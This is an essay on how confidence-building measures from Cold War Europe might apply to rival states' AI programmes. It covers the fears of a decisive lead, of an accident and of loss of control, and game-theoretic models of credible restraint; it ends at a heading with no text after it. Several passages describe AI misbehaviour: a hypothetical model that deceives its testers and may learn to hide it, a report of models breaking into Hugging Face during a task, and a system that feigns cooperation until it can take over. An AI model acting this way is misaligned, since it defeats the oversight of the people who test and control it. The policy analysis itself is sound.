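# What confidence-building measures on AI would need to reassure states against

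## Confidence-building measures and the surprise attacks they guarded against

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce each other's fears through information, contact or self-restraint, without limiting arms as such. Examples include telling neighbours about a large military exercise six weeks ahead and keeping a direct line open for emergencies, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do in 1963. The term entered diplomacy in 1975, with an agreement between the Western states, the Soviet bloc and the neutral countries of Europe, and governments have since applied the idea to outer space and cybersecurity. Recently, researchers, AI companies and some governments have called for confidence-building measures on AI too.

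Diplomats designed the European confidence-building measures around a single fear, that a military exercise would turn out to be the start of an invasion. Governments have several fears about a rival's AI, all much less concrete. The rival may be racing for a decisive lead, its systems may cause an accident, or it may lose control of them.

Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian scholar of security policy, described the purpose of confidence-building measures as conveying "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats", a phrase that later writers took up. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, traces the wording to a 1977 article by Holst and Karen Alette Melander. This is a demanding test, because a state offering reassurance must address whatever threats the other side fears and prove that they are absent, with evidence that a state preparing an attack would struggle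 to produce.

*Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues, 1984) quotes a softer definition that Holst offered later: arrangements to enhance "assurance of mind and belief in the trustworthiness of the states". This definition may suit regions at war, where Dewitt wanted to apply it, but it is hard to tell when a measure has met it. With the 1977 definition, one can at least ask which threat a measure addresses, what evidence it provides, and why anyone should believe that evidence.

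Neither version involves cutting weapons. Richard Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* sorts the European measures into five kinds: exchanges of information about forces, communication links, access for observers and inspectors, advance notification of activities, and constraints on activities. Only the constraints restrict what a state may do, and they mostly limit how it uses its forces rather than their size.

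### How an exercise could hide an invasion

Before invading, an army has to move divisions towards the border with their tanks, artillery and supplies, and it may call up reservists. By the 1970s satellites and other intelligence could detect much of this, but an ordinary large exercise looks much the same until the last day. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in an article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that the first confidence-building measures addressed the worry that a state could use its regular large manoeuvres to launch a surprise attack.

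Advance notice helps to distinguish a real exercise from preparations for an attack. Suppose every state must announce any exercise above a certain size some weeks ahead, giving its place, dates, purpose and numbers. This is little burden for a state with nothing to hide, since it plans its exercises long in advance anyway. A state planning an attack can announce a sham exercise, but then its preparations must match the announcement while foreign officers watch. Or it can say nothing, but then any large concentration of forces that its neighbours spot is a breach of the rules, whatever its purpose. Inspection makes an unannounced build-up harder to hide, because a neighbour that suspects one can ask to go and look, and a refusal would also be a warning.

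Darilek calls this a "double bind," in which the attacker either complies and risks detection or breaks the rules and gives up surprise. The argument holds even if states don't trust each other, as long as hiding an attack within the rules is harder than obeying them honestly.

### Helsinki and Stockholm

The first version of these measures was weak. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, committed them to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. The host could choose whether to invite observers, and there were no inspections. On Soviet territory, the rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the European frontier. The superpowers had little interest in even these measures; according to Darilek, the neutral and non-aligned countries pushed for them.

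States used the rules, but selectively. According to the OSCE article, they announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller manoeuvres, and observers attended 19 of those.

Critics soon pointed out that a state could announce an exercise, or even invite observers, as a deceptive prelude to an attack. The measure would then have created unjustified confidence. The Helsinki measures offered no protection against this, and they did not stop states from using exercises to frighten their neighbours. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near the Polish border while reformers in Poland were threatening the country's Soviet-allied government.

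The second version took more than two years to negotiate in Stockholm and depended on Moscow accepting foreign inspectors, which it did in late summer 1986. The agreement is in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), and its main provisions compare with Helsinki's as follows.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
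|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that triggers notice | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops |
| Observers | at the host's discretion | compulsory from 17,000 troops; from 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Inspection | none | on request, on the ground, from the air or both |
| Very large exercises | no limit | over 40,000 troops only if in the annual calendar; over 75,000 only if announced by 15 November two calendar years earlier |
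| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the frontier | as far as the Urals |

The inspection rule was the main novelty. A state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area, giving its reasons, and the neighbour could not delay the visit by disputing them. The neighbour had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours on site, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars.

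States had no general right to refuse inspections, but none had to accept more than three a year, or more than one from the same state, and sensitive installations stayed closed. Darilek thought three might be too few to prevent a misunderstanding, let alone an attack. Exercises above 40,000 troops only had to be listed in the calendar that each state sent out by 15 November for the following year. The State Department's introduction describes this as a year's notice, but an exercise in early January could follow the calendar by about seven weeks.

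The largest gap concerned alerts, which are exercises that commanders order without warning their troops. A state had to notify others of an alert only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek believed that states could still stage large alerts "with impunity" during a crisis. Richter, however, holds that the limits on very large exercises ruled out alerts of that size. The agreement's wording allows both readings.

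It is unclear whether these measures eased the Cold War. The first observations under the new rules, in 1987, confirmed that states were complying. But Fisher points out that nobody has shown that the measures caused the improvement in East–West relations, and that they may only have helped a change already under way. Darilek credits them with eroding military secrecy and surviving the crises of the early 1980s, but links the later cuts in forces to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The record is decent evidence that rivals will accept and follow such rules, but thin evidence that the rules prevent wars.

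### Four conditions, and what AI does to them

The European scheme rested on four conditions that its negotiators could mostly take for granted.

Confidence-building measures in Europe relied partly on states agreeing about what they feared. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek et al., 1986) reduces the Western aims to three: less use of force for political intimidation, less misunderstanding, and a smaller chance of surprise attack. In practice, all three concerned the same event, large numbers of troops gathering where they could threaten a neighbour, so one set of thresholds could serve all three aims.

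The preparations were also observable. An officer in the field could count soldiers and tanks, and the number meant roughly the same to both sides. The states that signed also commanded the forces involved, so a government that promised to announce its exercises was promising something about its own units.

The last condition was that warning had to arrive while the worried state could still act on it, such as by putting its own troops on alert. Forty-two days' notice left enough time for that, and so did an inspection that could be over within about four days of the request, though with less to spare. Some analysts doubted this even then, and thought a determined attacker could undergo several inspections without its purpose being detected.

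AI does not meet the first three conditions and may not meet the fourth. A government may fear a rival's success with AI or its failure, and evidence that eases one fear does not ease the other. The preparations are also hard to see. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe AI as a general-purpose technology, more like computers or the internal combustion engine than a missile. They add that outsiders cannot inspect a system's programming by looking at the machine. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show what the computers inside are doing. Private companies build most of the leading models, so a government may not know the facts its rival wants to hear. Whether there is enough time for a warning depends on how fast an advance in a laboratory could give one state power over another. If that took weeks, a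 notice period copied from Stockholm might end after the event it was meant to warn of.

### From armies to AI models

The early proposals for AI came from specialists in military affairs and stayed close to the Cold War models. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, wanted to prevent unintended wars. They suggested talks between academics and between armed forces, a code of conduct, more openness about how militaries test AI systems, and shared civilian research on safety. Their most developed idea was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement that regulated encounters between the American and Soviet navies at sea. It would set rules for how drones and other autonomous craft behave near foreign forces. This avoids part of the observation problem, since other states can watch what a drone does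 even if they cannot read its code. The precedent is mixed, as the United States and China have signed agreements on air and naval encounters but the incidents have continued.

In 2023 the discussion moved to the companies. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report six measures:

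- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- model and system cards, which are documents setting out a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results;
- provenance records and watermarks, which help people to recognise AI-made content;
- joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and table-top exercises;
- sharing datasets and evaluations.

The participants acknowledged weaknesses in these measures. A hotline works only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Outsiders often cannot check a system card, and a rival may have reasons to overstate or understate what its model can do.

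Governments have moved more slowly. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), set out a plan to map the risks of military AI first and then look for measures. Two years later, in a longer report with the same main title, Puscas found that calls for such measures had become frequent, but that states had held no advanced multilateral talks on what the measures would look like or who would take part.

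The fears behind these proposals are mostly related to the older fear of surprise attack. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, but they worried that competition would lead militaries to skimp on testing. The workshop concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception. A government that believed its rival was months from a decisive lead would learn almost nothing from a hotline or a watermark about whether that was true. Sharing information about incidents and evaluations would do more to show whether a developer can keep control of its models, but Shoker and colleagues left open what would count as an incident and why anyone would report one.

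## Three fears about a rival's AI, and what would have to be shown

One fear is that a rival will use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers, and to keep doing so. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

Loss of control differs from a serious accident in that the operators can no longer step in, though officials often treat the two as the same. If an air-defence program misidentifies an airliner as a missile and shoots it down, and an officer then switches the program off, that is an accident, however many people have died. Operators have lost control if the system has copied itself to other computers and nobody can switch it off.

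The warning times in this table are rough, and those for a decisive lead and for loss of control rest on disputed forecasts.

| Fear | What the worried government believes | Harm | Warning time | Claim that evidence would have to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | The rival is trying to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it, and may succeed | Subjugation, with nuclear deterrence no longer a protection | Perhaps months once AI does most AI research; years if progress is gradual | The rival is not seeking such a lead, cannot get it, or would not use it against other states' survival |
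| Serious accident | The rival will use systems before it understands how they fail, and the damage will cross borders | Failing infrastructure, or a military clash that nobody wanted | Minutes to days, mostly after the failure has begun | The rival finds serious faults before use, can stop a failing system, and will quickly tell others |
| Loss of control | The rival will build a system that it cannot stop | Anything up to human extinction | Unknown; none if the system hides its aims | The rival can control the systems it has, and will not build any that it cannot control |

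### A decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect a decisive lead think it would come about. First, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so even a small lead starts to widen by itself. The leading state then has its systems design and run new weapons, such as missile defences that could stop a nuclear strike or cyberattacks that could prevent one. Finally, it can easily disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes.

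*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for this fear. The jump in military power must be sudden, because otherwise other states could keep up with projects of their own or interfere with the leader's. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy a few of its enemy's cities is hard to coerce. A government could therefore lose the fear without learning anything about its rival's motives, if it became convinced that progress was gradual or that its own missile submarines would survive. If it is convinced of neither, the rival has to show that it does not want such a lead or would not abuse it, which is much harder.

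American officials voice this fear most openly. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and a leading figure in American AI policy, said that the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that he ranked this above worries about safety and jobs (*美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). In September he went further, saying that if China were to pull away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

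Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Bessent fears that China could use superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that nuclear security specialists also find it hard to believe.

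Chinese officials seem to expect something slower. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the RAND Corporation, found that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe experts who see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage and think that putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Qian links this view to China's strong robotics industry and shortage of advanced chips. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, describes a long contest over open and closed models, electricity and power grids, in which electricity replaces chips as the hard limit on growth.

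This evidence covers scientists and analysts better than leaders, and it may be going out of date. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take general AI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people think. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AI as capable as people but not yet in AI far beyond them. If so, a Chinese government that listens to its companies could soon come to expect a sudden jump.

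For now, Beijing's complaints about domination are mostly about slow containment. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing (2026) accused unnamed countries of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and said this had eroded trust between the great powers. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a comment in the state-run *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers could keep their rivalry from hardening into "domination or permanent confrontation".

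So the two capitals would want different evidence even under this one heading. Washington would want to know that China is not about to make a sudden leap. Beijing would probably care more about whether the United States means to use a long lead in chips to hold China back, and an American promise never to launch a disarming strike would not address that concern.

Other states would also need reassurance. Su and Jia, two scholars in Shanghai, warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) against treating AI as a repeat of the American–Soviet nuclear contest, partly because that comparison leaves out other countries. A decisive advantage is by definition an advantage over all states, so an understanding that satisfied the United States and China could leave India or France as worried as before.

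### A serious accident

A government that fears an accident thinks its rival's developers or armed forces will rely on a system before they know how it fails. It can fear this even if it does not think the rival is hostile.

The military version is older. Lonergan notes that a 2021 official Chinese position paper on military AI warned of deeper "strategic miscalculation" and the "escalation of conflicts". Qing argues that automated command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's error can escalate a conflict before anyone catches it. The essay also describes a civilian version, in which flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and the response came late because governments had different rules about what to report and when.

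Accidents can't be announced in advance, so the Stockholm agreement's 42-day notice period has no equivalent here. A worried government can, however, get evidence beforehand about testing and about whether the operators can shut a system down. After an accident, it needs a quick and credible explanation, because in the first hours a runaway program in its power grid will look much like an attack.

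The two governments have done more together on this fear than on the other two. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed talks that would include notice of AI incidents affecting national security, and Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". The American account of the summit mentions a channel for incidents, but Lonergan observes that the arrangement has no means of verification. In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

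However, admitting faults can show a rival which weaknesses to exploit. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the talks at a public event because they show China's "successes and failures". Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who reads these remarks has a good reason to report fewer failures.

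### Loss of control

Amadori and colleagues describe several ways humans could lose control of AI. At one extreme, a system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, then does so suddenly, perhaps without any warning to other states. At the other, AI systems replace people in one role after another until humans no longer decide anything important. Other states would have plenty of time to respond to this gradual change, but no particular moment at which to object. Either outcome would harm other countries as well as the one that built the system, so a government with this fear cannot protect itself by being careful with its own AI.

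Beijing's language on this has become much stronger. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI picked statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so the collection doesn't show how often officials say the opposite. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text of the speech, Xi also calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control".

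"Control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, though. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", by which they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It argues that Xi's explicit mention of *losing* control was new and probably did refer to AI systems misbehaving.

Qing's essay in *Qiushi* went further. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website printed the passage again eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was not a slip. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also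 gives three reasons for caution: some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and Qing does not ask anyone to slow down.

It is also unclear how high this fear ranks in Beijing. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that China's leaders worry more immediately that people will use AI to tear society apart. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, compares this reaction with that of Trump, who called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China and wanted to leave AI "exactly where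 it is". By November Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails". Bessent presented a new dialogue with China as protection against shared dangers, but warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

These statements show that officials in both capitals can now voice this fear without losing credibility, but they are weak evidence that either government would give up much to reduce it.

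It is also the hardest of the three fears to answer with evidence. A developer can test the systems it has today, but this fear is mainly about stronger ones. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher whom MIRI quotes, said in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. If he is right, no developer can honestly claim that it would control such a system, and the most it could show is that it will not build one until it knows how to control it.

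### Intent and competence

Intent-based reassurance is evidence that a state does not want to do harm, and competence-based reassurance is evidence that a state and its developers can prevent harm they do not want. Research on trust inside companies has a similar division. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability (skill in the relevant field), benevolence (goodwill towards them, apart from any personal gain) and integrity (keeping to principles they find acceptable).

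Ability corresponds to competence, while benevolence and integrity both belong to intent. Rival governments expect little benevolence from each other, so their trust in each other's intent has to depend more on integrity. A state that dislikes its rival may still keep its promises and have principles about what it will not do to other countries.

Good intentions offer almost no reassurance about accidents, because an engineer who sincerely wants a system to be safe can still miss the fault that brings it down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a Chinese commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, accepted that the models had no malice and were only pursuing their task, and did not accuse OpenAI of malice either. Zhong blamed an American policy that follows the market and pays too little attention to safety,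 so an assurance that nobody had meant any harm would not have addressed the complaint.

A rival's skill can worsen the fear of domination instead of easing it. In a company, people nearly always welcome a colleague's ability because they want the same work to succeed. But a government that fears domination does not want its rival's AI programme to succeed, so each proof of the rival's skill is bad news. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treated ability as specific to a field, so perhaps a developer could demonstrate skill at keeping AI safe without showing that it is good at making AI powerful.

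Proof that a state can control its AI reassures rivals only up to a point. As Amadori and colleagues note, those who expect one state to dominate the rest through AI assume that its operators will keep the technology under control. An AI system that nobody can direct is a poor weapon, so a state that proves it can direct its systems has removed one of the obstacles to using them against others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Mazarr discusses, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that when a rival builds a very powerful AI, a state's survival is at stake whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control.

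### Taking the risk in order to win

Some dangers are not clearly a matter of intent or competence. Suppose a government's own experts tell it that the next system carries a serious risk of escaping control, and it goes ahead because it would rather run that risk than come second. Its neighbours have good reason to be afraid, even though the government does not want a disaster and its experts have measured the danger correctly.

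Suppose a state decides whether to race by comparing the expected losses from racing and from holding back. Let *p* be the extra chance of disaster from racing and *D* how bad a disaster would be for the state. Let *q* be the extra chance of defeat from holding back and *L* how bad defeat would be. The state will race whenever *p* × *D* is smaller than *q* × *L*. If it thinks disaster and defeat are equally bad, and that holding back adds 30 percentage points to its chance of defeat, it will race even if that adds 10 or 25 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Better engineering lowers *p*, but *D* counts only the state's own losses, so the comparison leaves out harm to other countries, which never agreed to the risk.

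This makes Bessent's remark awkward, because a Chinese analyst who believes that Washington thinks "nothing else would matter" after defeat will give *L* an enormous value and conclude that Americans would accept almost any risk to avoid defeat. Chinese officials and state media have already voiced similar worries. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 of "reckless competition among countries". In a 2026 People's Daily interview, the questioner described some developed countries as pursuing superintelligence at full speed, and Yi Zeng replied that he preferred a slightly slower pace with solid safety foundations.

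Katzke and Futerman reply to the state that wants to race that anyone who thinks superintelligence could overwhelm a great power's armed forces should also think that losing control of it would endanger the state that built it. In that case, *D* cannot be much smaller than *L*. They argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, so evidence that a rival is holding back lowers *q* and weakens the case for racing. This is persuasive if leaders reason that way, but a leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction will set *p* near zero and race anyway.

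To calm this fear, a state would have to show that it would stop if the risk reached a certain level, even if that meant losing its lead. Test results alone do not show this, because a government can read an alarming result and carry on. General declarations of peaceful intent do not show it either.

### What a rival learns from a delayed model

Suppose an American company has finished training its strongest model. In the final tests the model deceives its testers, and the company announces that it will delay the release by three months for safety reasons.

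The announcement does little to reassure a Chinese analyst who fears a decisive American lead. The company has postponed selling the model, but its own researchers may still be using it, perhaps to build the next one. The announcement also reveals that a stronger model exists. If the company had stopped using the model internally and paused its next training run, that would be relevant to the analyst's fear, but it would cover only one company among several and would not bind the American government.

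The evidence is more reassuring about accidents, because the company tested for a serious fault, found one, and gave up some income as a result. How much this proves depends on what else could explain the delay. Suppose the analyst thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that a careful company would delay four models in ten for safety reasons, while a careless one would delay one in ten and use safety as an excuse. The announcement then moves the odds that the company is careful from even to four to one. If careless companies often blame safety when they are short of chips, say for three models in ten, the odds rise only to four to three.

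The delay could alarm an analyst worried about loss of control. The company deserves credit for noticing the deception, but its training produced a deceptive model, which may still be running on its computers. The analyst would want to know what the model had access to, and whether the repair removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it better. A press release about the delay is unlikely to include either.

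How much the delay shows about the company's willingness to gamble depends on what the company gave up by waiting. A company with a year's lead gives up little by waiting three months. The same delay would be much better evidence that it puts safety ahead of winning if a competitor were about to overtake it.

The lesson might not even apply if the company were Chinese. Bessent has said that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead. An American official who thinks this way would probably attribute a Chinese delay to a shortage of chips and learn nothing from it about Chinese caution.

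## When a promise of restraint is believable

A state that expects to lead in AI can promise not to use superior AI to threaten another state's survival, even when it is able to. Its rival must decide whether to believe the promise while the rival can still attack or sabotage the leader's AI programme. But the promise only starts to matter later, when the rival may be too weak to do either.

### Why a fully informed rival may still attack

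War destroys things that both sides want, so if two governments knew roughly how a war between them would end, both would be better off agreeing on a similar division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main explanations for why governments still fight. They may hide how strong or determined they are in order to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may face what is known as the commitment problem, where they understand each other perfectly but can't rely on a deal because one of them will have a reason to break it later and nobody can enforce it.

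The problem is worst when one side is about to become much stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how big the change has to be. In an invented example, two states are dividing an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Today the rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The declining state can expect 48 a year from fighting now (60 per cent of the remaining 80), and the rising state can expect 32. Both would do better by splitting the income evenly and staying at peace.

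But suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump to 80 per cent. It could then expect 64 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 50, and the declining state could keep at most 36. If the declining state cares about the long run, it will attack now. If the chance of winning were only going to rise to 60 per cent, the declining state could keep 52 later and would not attack. With losses from war this large, it would attack only if the jump were more than 25 percentage points. Powell's general condition is that peace breaks down when the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

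War can break out this way even when neither state is lying or wants a war. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have gained by promising not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, and Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

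*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would gladly give a guarantee and the declining state would accept it, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. AI could make this problem worse than usual. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that states that break treaties normally risk losing trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties.

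The theory may not fit AI as neatly as this suggests. It requires a large and sudden shift in power, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts of that kind as "exceedingly rare". *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) also objects that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is a fair one to raise about AI, because engineers would still know how to train a model after a data centre was bombed, and the attacker might face the same choice again two years later.

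Fearon did see one solution, which was for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some as well, so that they had less reason to attack. A state that leads in AI could similarly give its rivals chips or models, but it would give up part of the lead it had worked for.

### A model with two types of state

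Fearon deliberately assumed that both states knew each other's motives, but much of what a government wants to know about a rival's AI programme is what the rival intends to do with it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at two AI policy institutes, drop this assumption and ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use AI to "trample" them. Their appendices adapt Fearon's and Powell's work into a small game-theoretic model.

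The leading state in the game is one of two types. A restrained state gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive state gains a lot. Only the leading state knows its own type. The game then has three steps:

1. The leading state chooses a signal of restraint, which has some cost.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leading state acquires a decisive advantage, and either dominates the rival or holds back.

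Peace has a payoff of zero for both sides. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*. Domination by the leader reduces the rival's payoff by *V*, which is larger than *c*, so the rival would rather fight early than submit later. Domination is worth *G* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The examples below use *c* = 20, *V* = 100 and *G* = 80.

Reassurance is close to its hardest when the leader is certain to gain its advantage unless it is attacked, the rival knows this, and an attack is certain to prevent that advantage.

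### Four ways to pay for a promise

A bare promise has no drawbacks for the leader who makes it, so an aggressive leader would make it too. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon concluded that a signal is informative only if it has drawbacks that might deter a state with different intentions from sending it.

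Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, following earlier work by Fearon and by Kai Quek. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to abandon. A sunk cost is one the state pays at once, whatever it does later. An installment cost is one it pays later, also regardless of what it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. A reducible cost is one it pays at once but can recover through its later behaviour. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, because the state recovers part of the cost if war comes. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent would be a deposit that the state gets back only if it keeps its word.

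The table shows what happens in the game if each signal costs 90.

| Signal | Aggressive leader dominates | Leader of either type holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −10 | 0 | Both types hold back |
| Sunk cost | −10 | −90 | An aggressive leader who has paid will dominate |
| Installment cost | −10 | −90 | The same as for a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost | −10 | 0 | Both types hold back |

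A sunk cost cannot change what an aggressive leader does with its advantage, because the money is gone either way. It could still be useful if only restrained leaders were willing to pay it, but no price achieves that in this game, because aggressive leaders will pay more. Suppose the rival attacks any leader that does not pay. A restrained leader will spend up to 20 to avoid the attack, because it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive leader will spend up to 100, because it avoids the same loss and also gets the chance to dominate, which is worth another 80. At a price of 10, both types would pay and the rival would learn nothing. At 90, only an aggressive leader would pay, so the rival should treat the payment as a reason to attack.

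A state that intends to break a promise of restraint has the most to gain from being believed, and it is also the state its rival most needs to identify. Threats are different because a government that really cares about a disputed province has more reason to bear the expense of mobilising its army than one that is bluffing. Mobilisation is therefore evidence that it means to fight.

The result depends on the two types suffering equally from war. If a restrained government put the harm from war at 150 and an aggressive one put it at 20, a sunk cost of 120 would distinguish them. But a rival would need to know this about the two types before the payment could reassure it, and it is hard to see how the rival could find out.

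Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. Outside the model they may be slightly more useful, since a government that stopped paying would give its rivals some warning.

Tying hands works better because the penalty falls only on a leader that dominates. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader still gains 20 by dominating and goes ahead, but with a penalty of 80 it gains nothing. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as *G*, the gain from domination. Both types then accept it and hold back. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because the two types behave alike. The rival never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because even an aggressive leader will leave it alone.

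In the model, an aggressive leader ties its hands only because the rival will attack if it refuses. If the rival would never attack, the leader has no reason to accept a penalty.

A reducible cost has to reach the same size, *G*, to restrain an aggressive leader. Its practical advantage is that a state that has already handed over a deposit loses something concrete if it breaks its promise, whereas a damaged reputation hurts only if voters or foreign governments care. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, but there are few precedents for using them this way.

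In one special case, tying hands does reveal the leader's type. Suppose an aggressive leader hates leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to build equally powerful AI and catch up. If it agrees to a penalty of 110 for domination, its payoff is −30 if it dominates and −25 if it holds back. Both are worse than the −20 it would get from a war now, so it refuses the penalty and the rival attacks. A restrained leader agrees to the penalty, never incurs it, and stays at peace.

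For this to work, the penalty must be at least *G* + *c*, and the worry about an unused advantage must cost the aggressive leader at least *c*. A similar result holds for reducible costs, but not for sunk or installment costs. The rival does learn the truth here, but if the truth is bad, there is a war.

### How much doubt a rival can live with

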